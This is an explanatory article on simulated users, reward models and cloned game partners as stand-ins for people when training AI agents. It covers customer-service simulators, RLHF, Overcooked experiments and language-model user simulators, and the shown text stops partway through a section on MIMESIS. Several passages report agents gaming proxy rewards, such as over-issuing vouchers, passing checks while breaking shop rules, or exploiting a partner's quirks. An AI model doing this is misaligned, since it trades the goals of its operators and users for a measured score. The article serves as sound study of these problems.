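# Simulated people and preference feedback as stand-ins for humans in AI training

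## What a human stand-in does during training

Many AI systems work with people, for instance by answering customers, tutoring students or playing alongside human teammates. Those that learn by trial and error need more practice than people can readily supply, so developers often train them with a human stand-in, which is any program, model or recorded signal that takes a person's place. A stand-in may act as a person would, for instance by answering a message or making a move in a game, or judge as a person would, by giving a rating or picking the better of two answers. In both cases the system adapts to the stand-in before it meets real people, so it can perform poorly with them if the stand-in did not resemble them closely enough.

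### A customer-service agent and its simulated customer

In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to settle complaints about late, damaged or missing food orders at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The agent, meaning the AI system in training, was a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A second, larger LLM played the customer. The researchers gave it a written profile, based on anonymised service records, that described what the customer wants from the company, how much they talk, how readily they disclose the facts, how they handle conflict and how steady their temper is.

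The simulated customer opens with a complaint. The agent replies and may also make a decision, such as issuing a voucher. The simulated customer then answers, rates its satisfaction, and signals whether the conversation is over. The exchange stops when the customer is satisfied or flatly refuses, or after fifteen rounds.

At the end of the conversation, the customer's final rating becomes the main part of the agent's reward, the number the training algorithm uses as a measure of how well the conversation went. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. It does this by adjusting the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing what to do next given what it has observed. In this case, the algorithm ran conversations in groups of four, compared their rewards and shifted the policy towards what the agent had done in the higher-scoring ones.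 Over many rounds, the agent moves towards the behaviour that this particular customer rates highly.

A delivery company, however, wants complaints solved at a cost it can bear, and a customer's rating is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for that goal. Gao and colleagues set a limit of 30% on the share of conversations in which the agent hands out a voucher. When they trained the smaller of their two agents without any penalty for vouchers, the share reached 38.8%. A penalty that tightened whenever the agent exceeded the limit brought the share down to 30.8%. Simulated satisfaction was also higher with the penalty, at 2.74 on a five-point scale against 2.60 without it, so the extra vouchers did not improve the rating. Because all these ratings came from simulated customers, they show that the agent learned to please the simulator but leave open how real customers would have responded.

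### Deciding what happens next and deciding what counts as good

The simulated customer in this example wrote the reply, which determined what happened next, and gave the rating, which determined what counted as good. RL theory treats these as separate roles. The textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the environment as everything outside the agent and describes it with two functions.

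Let s be the conversation so far and a the agent's next action. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, which here means the old conversation plus the agent's message plus the customer's reply. Whoever writes the reply is therefore part of P. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to what the agent did, and whoever gives the rating supplies r. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

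J(π) = E[ Σ r(s, a) ],

the average total reward over all the conversations that π and P would produce together. (Most versions also give later rewards somewhat less weight.)

Developers can assign the two jobs, playing the user and grading the agent, to one model or to several. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a single prompt to have a language model reply to the agent as the user and grade it −1, 0 or 1 in the same output. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) separate the jobs in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. A language model writes the customer's messages but does not grade the agent. The score depends on whether the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and whether the agent told the customer the required facts. This makes the score hard to dispute, but it is still a proxy, because an agent can earn full marks even if it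 breaks the shop's rules by sending back an item without first asking the customer to confirm.

An error in either function can change which policy training selects. Suppose a shop's agent could follow policy A, which asks three questions before doing anything, or policy B, which acts on the customer's first message. Real customers answer all the questions half of the time and otherwise abandon the chat. A full set of answers always leads to a solved complaint, which scores 1, and an abandoned chat scores 0, so J(A) = 0.5. Policy B solves six complaints in ten, so J(B) = 0.6 and training should select B. If a simulated customer answers the questions nine times in ten, A scores 0.9 under the same scoring and training selects A. If the customers are real but a judge model marks down short conversations, giving B only two-thirds of the credit for each complaint it solves, B's score falls to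 0.4 and training again selects A, which still scores 0.5.

More generally, write Ĵ(π) for the value of a policy as measured with the stand-in, and e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) for the error. Training picks A over a truly better B whenever

e(A) − e(B) > J(B) − J(A).

An error does damage when it favours one policy over another by more than the true difference between them. If it overrates every policy by the same amount, it cancels on the left-hand side and does no harm.

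Data from Nubank, a digital bank in Brazil, illustrate the harmless kind of error. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four successive versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The worst version's failure score was 0.556 with simulated customers and 0.437 with real ones. Despite this sizeable error, it came last in both rankings. The best version came first in both, while the middle two changed places. Four versions make a small sample, and the bank was choosing among finished candidates rather than training against the simulator. RL requires more of a stand-in because it searches through a vast number of policies, and any policy that the stand-in overrates has an advantage.

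Small errors in the transition probabilities compound as a conversation gets longer, because the probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns. If a simulated customer cooperates at each turn with probability 0.95 and a real one with probability 0.8, five cooperative turns in a row happen 77% of the time in training and 33% of the time in use.

Controlled experiments support both halves of the argument, with some qualifications. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) kept the starting model, judges and scoring rubric fixed and changed only the simulated user. They then had 283 people compare the resulting agents. The agent trained with a language model prompted to play a user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained version, which is no detectable gain. The agent trained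 with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58%. Since the same judges provided the reward, the difference came from the simulated users' messages.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) also varied the source of the reward. With a judge model of 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training raised an agent's score on a benchmark of real user requests from about 29% to about 40%. Early runs with a judge of 3 billion parameters produced hardly any improvement. Once the judge was good enough, the source of the reward made little difference. With the best simulated user, the agent scored 41.1% when the separate judge supplied the reward and 41.4% when the simulated user did, a difference well within the noise. Another language model marked the benchmark, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison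 by people would be.

### The main kinds of stand-in

The practice of training AI with simulated people is older than language models. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, trace it to work on games such as Overcooked, Hanabi and Minecraft, in which researchers trained agents alongside simulated human players. *GenEnv* (2025) cites a much larger simulation, a society of more than ten thousand agents.

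| Kind of stand-in | How developers make it | Its usual job |
|---|---|---|
| Copied game partners | A model learns to predict recorded human moves, then plays by its own predictions (behaviour cloning) | Decides what happens next |
| Users played by language models | Developers instruct a language model to act as a user, or train it on real users' messages | Decides what happens next; sometimes also rates the agent |
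| Reward models and simulated annotators | A model learns to predict people's preferences, or a program or language model supplies the preferences itself | Decides what counts as good |
| Mathematical models of choice | Researchers write down a formula for how people pick between options | Turns observed choices into a reward, or generates artificial choices |
| Populations of simulated agents | Many simulated characters interact in a shared setting | Decides how a group responds; can also supply approval or sanctions |

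The rows overlap. A reward model usually contains a mathematical model of choice, and a simulated society consists largely of characters played by language models. The second row also covers a wide range. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders simulated users from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones. It finds that the reward grows more elaborate across this range, from a single signal of task success to separate reward models for qualities such as empathy.

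### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of a stand-in as judge is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. People compare pairs of the agent's outputs and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those choices. The agent then trains by RL to score well on the reward model, which can rate any number of outputs that no person ever sees. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran the three steps at the same time for agents that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose. Between half an hour and five hours of their work was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks. The researchers also compared the contractors with an early simulated annotator,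 a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Developers of chatbots apply the same method to pairs of written answers. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as part of the method's core objective. They do this because the reward model's score is a proxy that, on Lambert's account, is at best correlated with the chatbot's performance, and training too hard on it makes the results worse, a problem called over-optimisation. In a variant called AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people.

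### Why developers replace people, and what they lose

The oldest reason to use a stand-in is cost. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that an RL system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to rate all of it would be prohibitively expensive. With their reward model, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Using one stand-in to both play the user and supply the reward also saves computation. Naous and colleagues needed less than half as much computation for a training run when they took the reward from the simulated user instead of a separate judge.

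Simulation can also save time. At Nubank, a batch of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes on average. Alcobaça and colleagues report that the time per version of the agent fell from 21.2 days to 4.4 after the bank adopted simulation. However, the two figures come from different agents, and the team had presumably learned from building the first.

Repeatability gets less attention but may matter more for RL. Recorded conversations show only how a customer replied to the message the agent actually sent, while a simulated customer can reply to any message the agent might send. The algorithm in the Meituan study depends on this because it learns by comparing several attempts at the same complaint, and a real customer would remember the earlier attempts. Repetition also exposes unreliable agents. Yao and colleagues ran each of their shop tasks repeatedly and found that a leading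 model of 2024 solved about 61% of them on a single attempt but only about 25% on all of eight attempts.

Finally, simulation keeps people away from a system that does not work yet. Early in training, an agent says many useless things, and at a bank some could be harmful. Nubank tested 29 configurations of a card-management agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and found failed tool calls, as well as one configuration that could not process tool calls at all. Only the chosen configuration reached a live trial, where it raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human help by 8.8 percentage points.

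The losses are harder to quantify. One is the terseness of much ordinary human behaviour. In 89% of Nubank's real conversations the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with only 22% of simulated conversations. An agent that practises on talkative customers gets little practice at working out what a curt one means. Another loss is variety. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that the further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant suppresses the breadth and ambiguity of real users, and that such an assistant is the wrong tool for playing a person.

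A real person also has something at stake. Lin and Tomlin give the example of a simulated shopper told to buy a first espresso machine. It accepts any reasonable suggestion because nothing in its instructions gives it a reason to refuse. Someone spending their own money considers the weekly cleaning and the trouble of getting spare parts, and looks at three or four options. An agent trained on the simulated shopper has no reason to learn to ask about such things.

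When one model does everything, the simulated person's reactions and the reward may also stop being independent of each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a set-up in which the same language model, under three different prompts, serves as the policy, the transition function and the reward function. If that model is wrong about what annoys people, the simulated customer will not be annoyed when a real one would be, and the rating will not fall, so neither signal can correct the other.

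## Game partners copied from human play

The rules of a cooperative video game determine the score, so the reward is correct whoever the agent practises with. If the agent then plays badly with real people, the likely cause is how its practice partners behaved. Games therefore isolate one of the two jobs of a stand-in, deciding what happens next. Researchers compared several ways of building game partners before language models were good enough to simulate a customer.

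### How a clone learns and why it drifts

The most direct way to copy human players is behaviour cloning. Researchers record people playing together and cut each game into pairs (s, a), where s is the state of the game at one moment and a is the move the person made next. A neural network takes s as its input and gives every possible move a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded moves as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

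−log π̂(a | s)

over all the pairs, where π̂ is the clone's policy. The score of the game plays no part in this. To use the clone as a partner, the researchers feed it the current state, draw a move from its probabilities, let the game advance and repeat.

In training, the network sees only states that people reached, but in play its own moves determine which states it reaches. Eventually it makes a move that no person would have made and reaches a state that is rare or absent in the recordings. Its predictions there are little better than guesses, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each familiar state and, in the worst case, never recovers. An error can come at any of the T moves in a game and on average spoils half of the game, so the expected loss is at most about εT²/2 moves. With one error per thousand moves and a game of 400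 moves, the clone loses about 70 moves on average, compared with 0.4 if it recovered immediately after each error.

Training an agent by RL with such a partner makes the problem worse. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) points out that the agent has an incentive to exploit the clone's biases by taking the game into situations that do not arise when two people play together. The clone is least reliable in those situations.

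### Self-play and private conventions

The main alternative in the 2010s was self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. It needs no human data, and it produced programs that beat human experts at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argued that this success depended on the games being competitive, because an opponent who plays worse than expected can only help the agent. In the paper's illustration, an agent chooses the move that guarantees 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. When the players share the score, the agent chooses the move that leads to 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

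Copies of an agent can also settle on conventions that no person shares. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, agents that had trained together used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. This code works between copies, but a human partner would take the hints to be only about color.

Bargaining agents face a similar risk of drifting from human language. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) collected a large set of negotiations between people and trained models to imitate them. It then trained an agent to get better deals against a fixed model that imitated the human negotiators. Agents that pursued their goals negotiated much better than agents that only predicted what a person would say. However, a reward for good deals gives the agent no reason to keep writing as people do. A fixed partner cannot help it invent a code, but the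 agent can still drift towards any wording that happens to win concessions from that partner. The paper leaves to future work how to make the agent's sentences more varied "without diverging from human language".

### The 2019 Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

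The researchers used five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that players easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for some jobs than for others. Coordination Ring is a loop, so players going in opposite directions block each other. Forced Coordination separates the players, and neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better if they notice that they can pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

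For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of online workers and split the recordings at random into two sets. They trained one clone on the first set to be the agent's practice partner and another on the second set for testing. If one clone had filled both roles, the agent might have scored well only because it had learned that clone's quirks. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same position. In the first three kitchens, most clones scored about as well as an average person when paired with copies of themselves. They did considerably worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

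The team compared the practice clone with agents trained by self-play, by population-based training, and by RL with the practice clone. In their population-based training, three agents learned together, and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. The team also trained a benchmark agent with the test clone, to see how well an agent could do if it knew its partner exactly. In most kitchens, an agent that practised with a competent clone from the start learned to stand back and let the clone cook, so the researchers began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone.

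With the test clone as partner, the agents from self-play and population-based training scored far below what they achieved among themselves, and struggled to match even the plain clone. The clone-trained agent beat them and came closer to the benchmark. A further experiment with a planning program, in two of the kitchens, was less encouraging. The planner did well if it had the test clone's exact policy. If it planned around the practice clone and then met the test clone, the pair often fell into loops and earned little or nothing, although both clones came from the same pool of recordings. (All players in this experiment always chose their most probable move, which made loops more likely.)

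In the study with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) or population-based training (p < 0.01), but its advantage was smaller than when its partners were clones. It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people. The overall result excludes games in which participants mainly tested the agent's reactions or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

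Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in it, and participants learned to get out of the way. The clones could not learn during a game, so testing with them exaggerated the harm done by an inflexible agent. For the same reason, the clone-trained agent could not learn to make use of a partner who adapts.

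Later work showed that an agent's performance depends heavily on the quality of the clone it practises with. Yang and colleagues tried to build a single clone that would work in kitchens absent from its training data, and gave it the full state of the game instead of the hand-picked features used in 2019. In the test kitchens this clone never delivered a soup. Its prediction error still looked respectable, mainly because the recorded players waited on more than half of all steps and the clone put too much probability on waiting. When Yang and colleagues started the network from the weights of a self-play agent and then trained it on the same recordings, the clone could cook, although its prediction error hardly changed. An agent that practised with the first clone did worse than plain self-play, while agents that practised with the improved versions did best in almost every kitchen, sometimes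 by slim margins. Both the recordings and the test partners came from a simulated human, so these results don't show how the agents would do with real players.

### Variety without human data

A clone is noisier than a self-play agent, so Carroll and colleagues considered whether theirs had helped only by exposing the agent in training to more situations, regardless of any resemblance to a person. They thought this unlikely. Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea considerable support with a method called Fictitious Co-Play.

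The method has two stages. The researchers first train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting weights, and keep three versions of each, from the beginning, the middle and the end of its training. Independent agents settle on different conventions, for example about who steps aside when two players meet, and the earlier versions represent less skilled players. In the second stage the researchers freeze all these partners and train a new agent to maximise its average score across the pool:

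J_pool(π) = E[ J(π, p) ], with a partner p drawn at random from the pool for each game.

Since the partners cannot change, the new agent has to adapt to them. No single convention will do, because different partners follow different ones.

Tests with a held-out clone only approximate play with a human, but they show which parts of the method mattered. The full method averaged 10.6 soups per game with the clone, against 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding partners also raised the average, from 8.4 soups with a pool based on four agents to 10.6 with one based on 32, after which the gains levelled off.

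Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than self-play, a jointly trained population and a clone-trained agent (p < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred it to the clone-trained agent, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.047). This may be partly because people spend much of their time in these games standing still, and Fictitious Co-Play learns to work round such partners by training with half-trained agents, which stand still fairly often, while fully trained ones rarely do.

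The comparison put behaviour cloning at a disadvantage, however. Strouse and colleagues built their clones from five recorded games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in 2019, and the clones were again weak in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Building a pool of partners without human data also requires a known reward that reflects what people want from the task. If people approach a task in ways its official scoring doesn't reflect, such a pool cannot capture the difference.

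### Partners drawn from a generative model

A pool of 32 agents covers a limited number of playing styles, and the number of possible styles grows quickly with the complexity of the game. GAMMA, a method introduced by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replaces the fixed pool with a model that can produce new partners. The model's encoder compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises how a player behaved. Its decoder predicts the player's next move from z and the game so far. To create a partner, the researchers draw a new z at random and let the decoder play. The new partner's style may lie between two recorded styles or combine features of several.

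The recordings can come from simulated agents, from people or from both. In the last case, the researchers train the model on simulated games, adjust it with a small number of human games, and then draw z from the region in which the human games lie. They tested nine kinds of agent with 80 real players, in Counter Circuit and in a harder version of it with two kinds of soup, where a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. These are the average scores for most of them:

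| Practice partners | Human data used | Counter Circuit | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of that pool | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Pool trained to be more varied | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of the varied pool | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human players | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
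| Generative model of the varied pool, adjusted to human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The clone did far better here than it had in 2021. In the harder kitchen, the agent trained with it scored more than twice as high as the Fictitious Co-Play agent, and well above the agents trained with any pool used without a generative model. Simulated variety apparently covers human play less well as the number of possible strategies grows. Combining simulated and human data gave the highest score in both kitchens, but the lead over the clone-trained agent in the harder one was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Neither was the generative model's gain over the more varied pool in Counter Circuit (p = 0.64).

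A generative model also reproduces the gaps in its data. Another pool of partners in the study never learned to use tomatoes, because its training method discouraged mixing strategies that could spoil each other's soup. The model built from that pool did not use them either, and agents trained with partners from the pool or the model did badly with people in the harder kitchen.

Liang and colleagues also show why testing with clones is a doubtful substitute for testing with people. An agent that has practised with one clone can exploit another, even one made from different recordings. With a held-out clone as partner, the agent trained on combined data had no lasting advantage over the clone-trained agent, but it scored 70% more with real players in Counter Circuit.

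### New partners in new kitchens

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had written more than 700 papers on cooperation with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. In nearly all of them, researchers tested agents in their training kitchens. A household robot would face new people and new homes at once. A 2025 study found that self-play across many randomly generated kitchens prepared an agent surprisingly well for human partners, but an attempt to add a variety of partners in that study did not work well.

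Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work. They trained six partners by self-play across generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with this pool, again across generated kitchens. They also trained the agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends on what the partner does, so predicting it well requires some internal model of the partner.

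Most of the evidence comes from simulated partners. In a simple task where two agents had to meet at the same goal, the new agent scored about twice as high as an agent trained by self-play in many environments when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar. In the five original Overcooked kitchens, the new agent scored highest with independently trained AI partners and with partners copied from human play, even though it had not trained in any of those kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 newly generated ones.

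Zhang and colleagues ran a narrower test with real people, in which 73 participants played in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than five rivals, including agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and by self-play across many kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The rivals did not include a clone-trained agent or one trained with generated partners, the two approaches that had done best with people in the harder kitchen in 2024. The study is therefore good evidence that combining varied kitchens with varied partners works well, but it does not settle whether this makes human data unnecessary. It is also uncertain how far variety can replace realism when language models play the users.

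One analysis suggests that training with varied partners taught the agent to gauge a partner's skill. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether an AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it grew more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the classifier's estimates loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience the participants reported. The agent also behaved differently with skilled partners and beginners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, and to finish filling another pot itself if the partner was a beginner, which secured at least one soup.

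### An assistant that cannot see the goal

In Overcooked both players know the goal from the start, but an assistant usually has to work out what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person has a plan for a house, and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. The building area measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and with ten block types, including air, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point and each incorrect one loses a point, whichever player makes it.

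Laidlaw and colleagues treat this as an assistance game, in which two players share a reward that only the human fully knows. The assistant learns about the reward by watching the person, so it needs a human model whose actions reveal the plan realistically. Earlier studies had created the human player with RL or planning, but players made this way can behave very differently from people. Of the approaches Laidlaw and colleagues compared, the best human models used piKL, which combines imitation with search. The program looks ahead for moves that advance the building, while a clone of human play keeps its choices close to what a person would do. Looking ahead makes up for some of the clone's lack of competence without turning it into a perfect builder.

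The training algorithm mattered as well as the human model. A standard RL algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about the plan were mostly wrong and lowered its score. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to plan ahead. The researchers compared the algorithms on unfamiliar houses, using a human model based on imitation as the simulated person. Working alone, the simulated person completed 70.8% of the house with about 200 block actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8% and the simulated person needed 158 actions. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm.

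Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The player in this game communicates only by moving and by placing and breaking blocks, so the human model doesn't need to produce language.

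## Users played by language models

Researchers trained dialogue systems with simulated users long before language models could hold a conversation. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) applied RL to an air-travel information system and drew the simulated user's replies from a table of probabilities for each type of answer to each type of question. Since a reply depended mainly on the system's last question, the user could change goals, asking for a flight to Boston and then for one to Denver. Schatzmann and colleagues (2007) solved this by giving the user a goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the centre of town, and an agenda of things it still had to say, which hand-written rules updated after each turn. Both kinds of user exchanged coded acts, such as "inform: price = cheap", and could react only in ways their designers had foreseen. Kang notes that developers continued to build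 dialogue systems with simulated users after the move to language models. They can now describe a customer in ordinary prose, and the model playing that customer replies in ordinary prose too.

### One τ-bench conversation

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues' test of customer-service agents, GPT-4 plays the customer from a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one instruction, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

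The agent has the shop's rules and 15 tools, mostly small programs that look up or change records. In a successful conversation, the customer might open with both requests. The agent asks for her name and ZIP code, finds her account with one tool, and uses two more to read the order and the prices of other beds and chairs. It then has to notice that the rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. It works out that the return would refund $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64, and tells her both figures. GPT-4, which sees the messages but not the tool calls, chooses the return. The agent lists the details, waits for a yes, and calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. GPT-4 then sends a signal that ends the conversation.

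A program now calculates the reward,

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the shop's database exactly matches the one correct final version, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one amount scores 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

This check works only if the instruction leads to a single outcome. If it left open which card should receive the refund, GPT-4 might choose a different one each time, and the program would fail a competent agent. Yao and colleagues therefore repeatedly tested each instruction with an agent and rewrote it until they found no more ambiguities. They ran every shop task more than 40 times. Even so, a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction caused four of the 40 failed conversations they read.

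The precision also limits the kinds of customer that can be simulated. Mei Davis's preferences are all settled in advance, and she can't change her mind because the stored answer would then be wrong. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. In one conversation it accepted a lamp the agent had recommended without checking that the lamp had the features the customer was supposed to want. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that a good agent should cope with all of them. That is fair, but an agent in training adapts to how often such mistakes happen, and nobody had matched their frequency to that of real customers.

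Newer tests keep the same basic design. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a language model with a predefined goal plays a customer who talks to an agent with tools. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom setting in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as a caller does when technical support talks them through a repair.

### Why a helpful assistant makes a poor user

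Lin and Tomlin give five reasons why a model trained to be a helpful assistant, such as GPT-4, plays a user poorly. The first is that it has too much knowledge, which they illustrate with a tutor that practises on a simulated student.

A language model will agree to play a beginner in linear algebra, but it understands every explanation at once, corrects the tutor's subtle errors, and will even prove a graduate-level theorem while still claiming to be a beginner. If the tutor's reward depends on whether the student understands, good and bad explanations both earn it. An algorithm that compares several attempts at the same lesson, like the one in the Meituan study, cannot learn from them if they all get full marks.

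A language model playing a user also retains details better than a person would, because the whole conversation stays in its context, the text it reads before each reply. An early detail is as available to it as the last message. Training with such a user gives an agent no incentive to be brief or to repeat important points. Lin and Tomlin mention coding agents, which could produce a 10,000-line change all at once, although a human colleague would need smaller pieces to check it.

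Their third reason is that assistants comply too readily. Many patients withhold important facts from a doctor, or don't recall them until asked in the right way. A simulated patient has all the relevant facts in its instruction and recites them. A developer can add a rule such as "don't mention this unless asked", but Lin and Tomlin doubt that anyone can write enough such rules. They also point out that writing them is hardly better than telling the agent to ask more questions.

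Fourth, the model has no stable beliefs. It may correctly explain how to compare decimals and elsewhere state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. People are also inconsistent, but in more predictable ways, such as when a fact threatens their identity. If a simulated user changes its mind for reasons that would not persuade a person, the agent learns the wrong lessons about what persuades people. Finally, the model has no goals of its own, as with the simulated espresso shopper, and telling it to be persistent only makes it stubborn.

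Lin and Tomlin argue that a weaker model playing the user would not have the same limitations as a human. A small model may lose track of a long conversation, whereas a human beginner usually knows what they asked for but struggles with the algebra.

Lin and Tomlin argue from examples and do not measure how often these failures occur. Kang, who also considers assistants the wrong tool for this role, recommends a base model, which has only learned to predict text that people wrote. Let c be the conversation so far, u the user's next message, and z everything about the writer that the conversation leaves open, such as age, mood and knowledge. The probability of a human message is then

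p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

an average over all the people who might be writing, weighted by how likely each is. A base model approximates this mixture, which training as an assistant then narrows. Kang compared the two types of model across seven model families and five collections of conversations. The base models came closer to what people actually wrote and kept more of its variety. To combine the strengths of both types, he also had a base model propose several messages and an assistant pick one without editing it.

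Using a base model to play the user addresses the complaint about eagerness well. It may not solve the problem of memory, because a base model also reads the whole conversation.

### Adding data from people

A bare role-play instruction, as in τ-bench, needs no human data. A more detailed prompt gives the simulated user a persona and instructions about its behaviour, as in the profiles of Meituan's customers. Such instructions are easy to overdo. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which hand-written directives produced exaggerated behaviour, and the effect depended on which model played the user.

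Kang uses life stories instead of lists of traits. He collects the stories by asking a base model to "tell me about yourself" many times, then matches them to real survey respondents by traits such as age, education and income. When the model answered Pew Research Center questions as the author of a story, its answers came closer to the real distribution than those from existing persona methods. This tested survey answers, whereas a user in conversation also has to react to what an agent does.

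A developer with a log of real conversations can open each simulation with a message that somebody sent and let the model write the user's later turns. Only the first turn is then sure to have the typos and missing details of a real message. An example from Phan and colleagues suggests how far the model's turns can depart from human ones even when everything before them is real. A learner of English had asked a chatbot to correct some sentences. The chatbot claimed to have added missing commas, but its corrected sentences did not contain them. The learner thanked it and moved on. When the researchers gave the same conversation to three leading commercial models and asked for the learner's next message, all three pointed out the chatbot's mistake, which would have been useful from an assistant but was a poor prediction of what this learner wrote.

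Training the simulator on users' messages affects every turn it writes. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called UserLM. Developers usually train a chatbot to predict the assistant's side of a conversation, but UserLM learns to predict the user's side. This is behaviour cloning with messages in place of game moves. It has the same weakness as in Overcooked, because a new agent may lead the clone into conversations unlike any in the log.

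Naous and colleagues found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They also found that GPT-4o's score on coding and maths problems solved in conversation fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user. They attribute the drop to more realistic users, but a simulator that wrote nonsense would also lower the score. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the same agent's success rate with real people.

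Logs also leave out why people write what they write. Someone may answer "ok, thanks" because the reply was perfect or because they have given up. According to Phan and colleagues, for the ThoughtTrace dataset (Jin and colleagues, 2026), people who had talked to an AI assistant reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. A simulator can learn from these reports to write a private thought and then a message based on it, sending only the message to the agent. The reports include only what people noticed about their own thinking and were willing to write down.

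### How Meta trained MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, combined several of these methods in a simulator called MIMESIS. They trained versions with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3.5 models.

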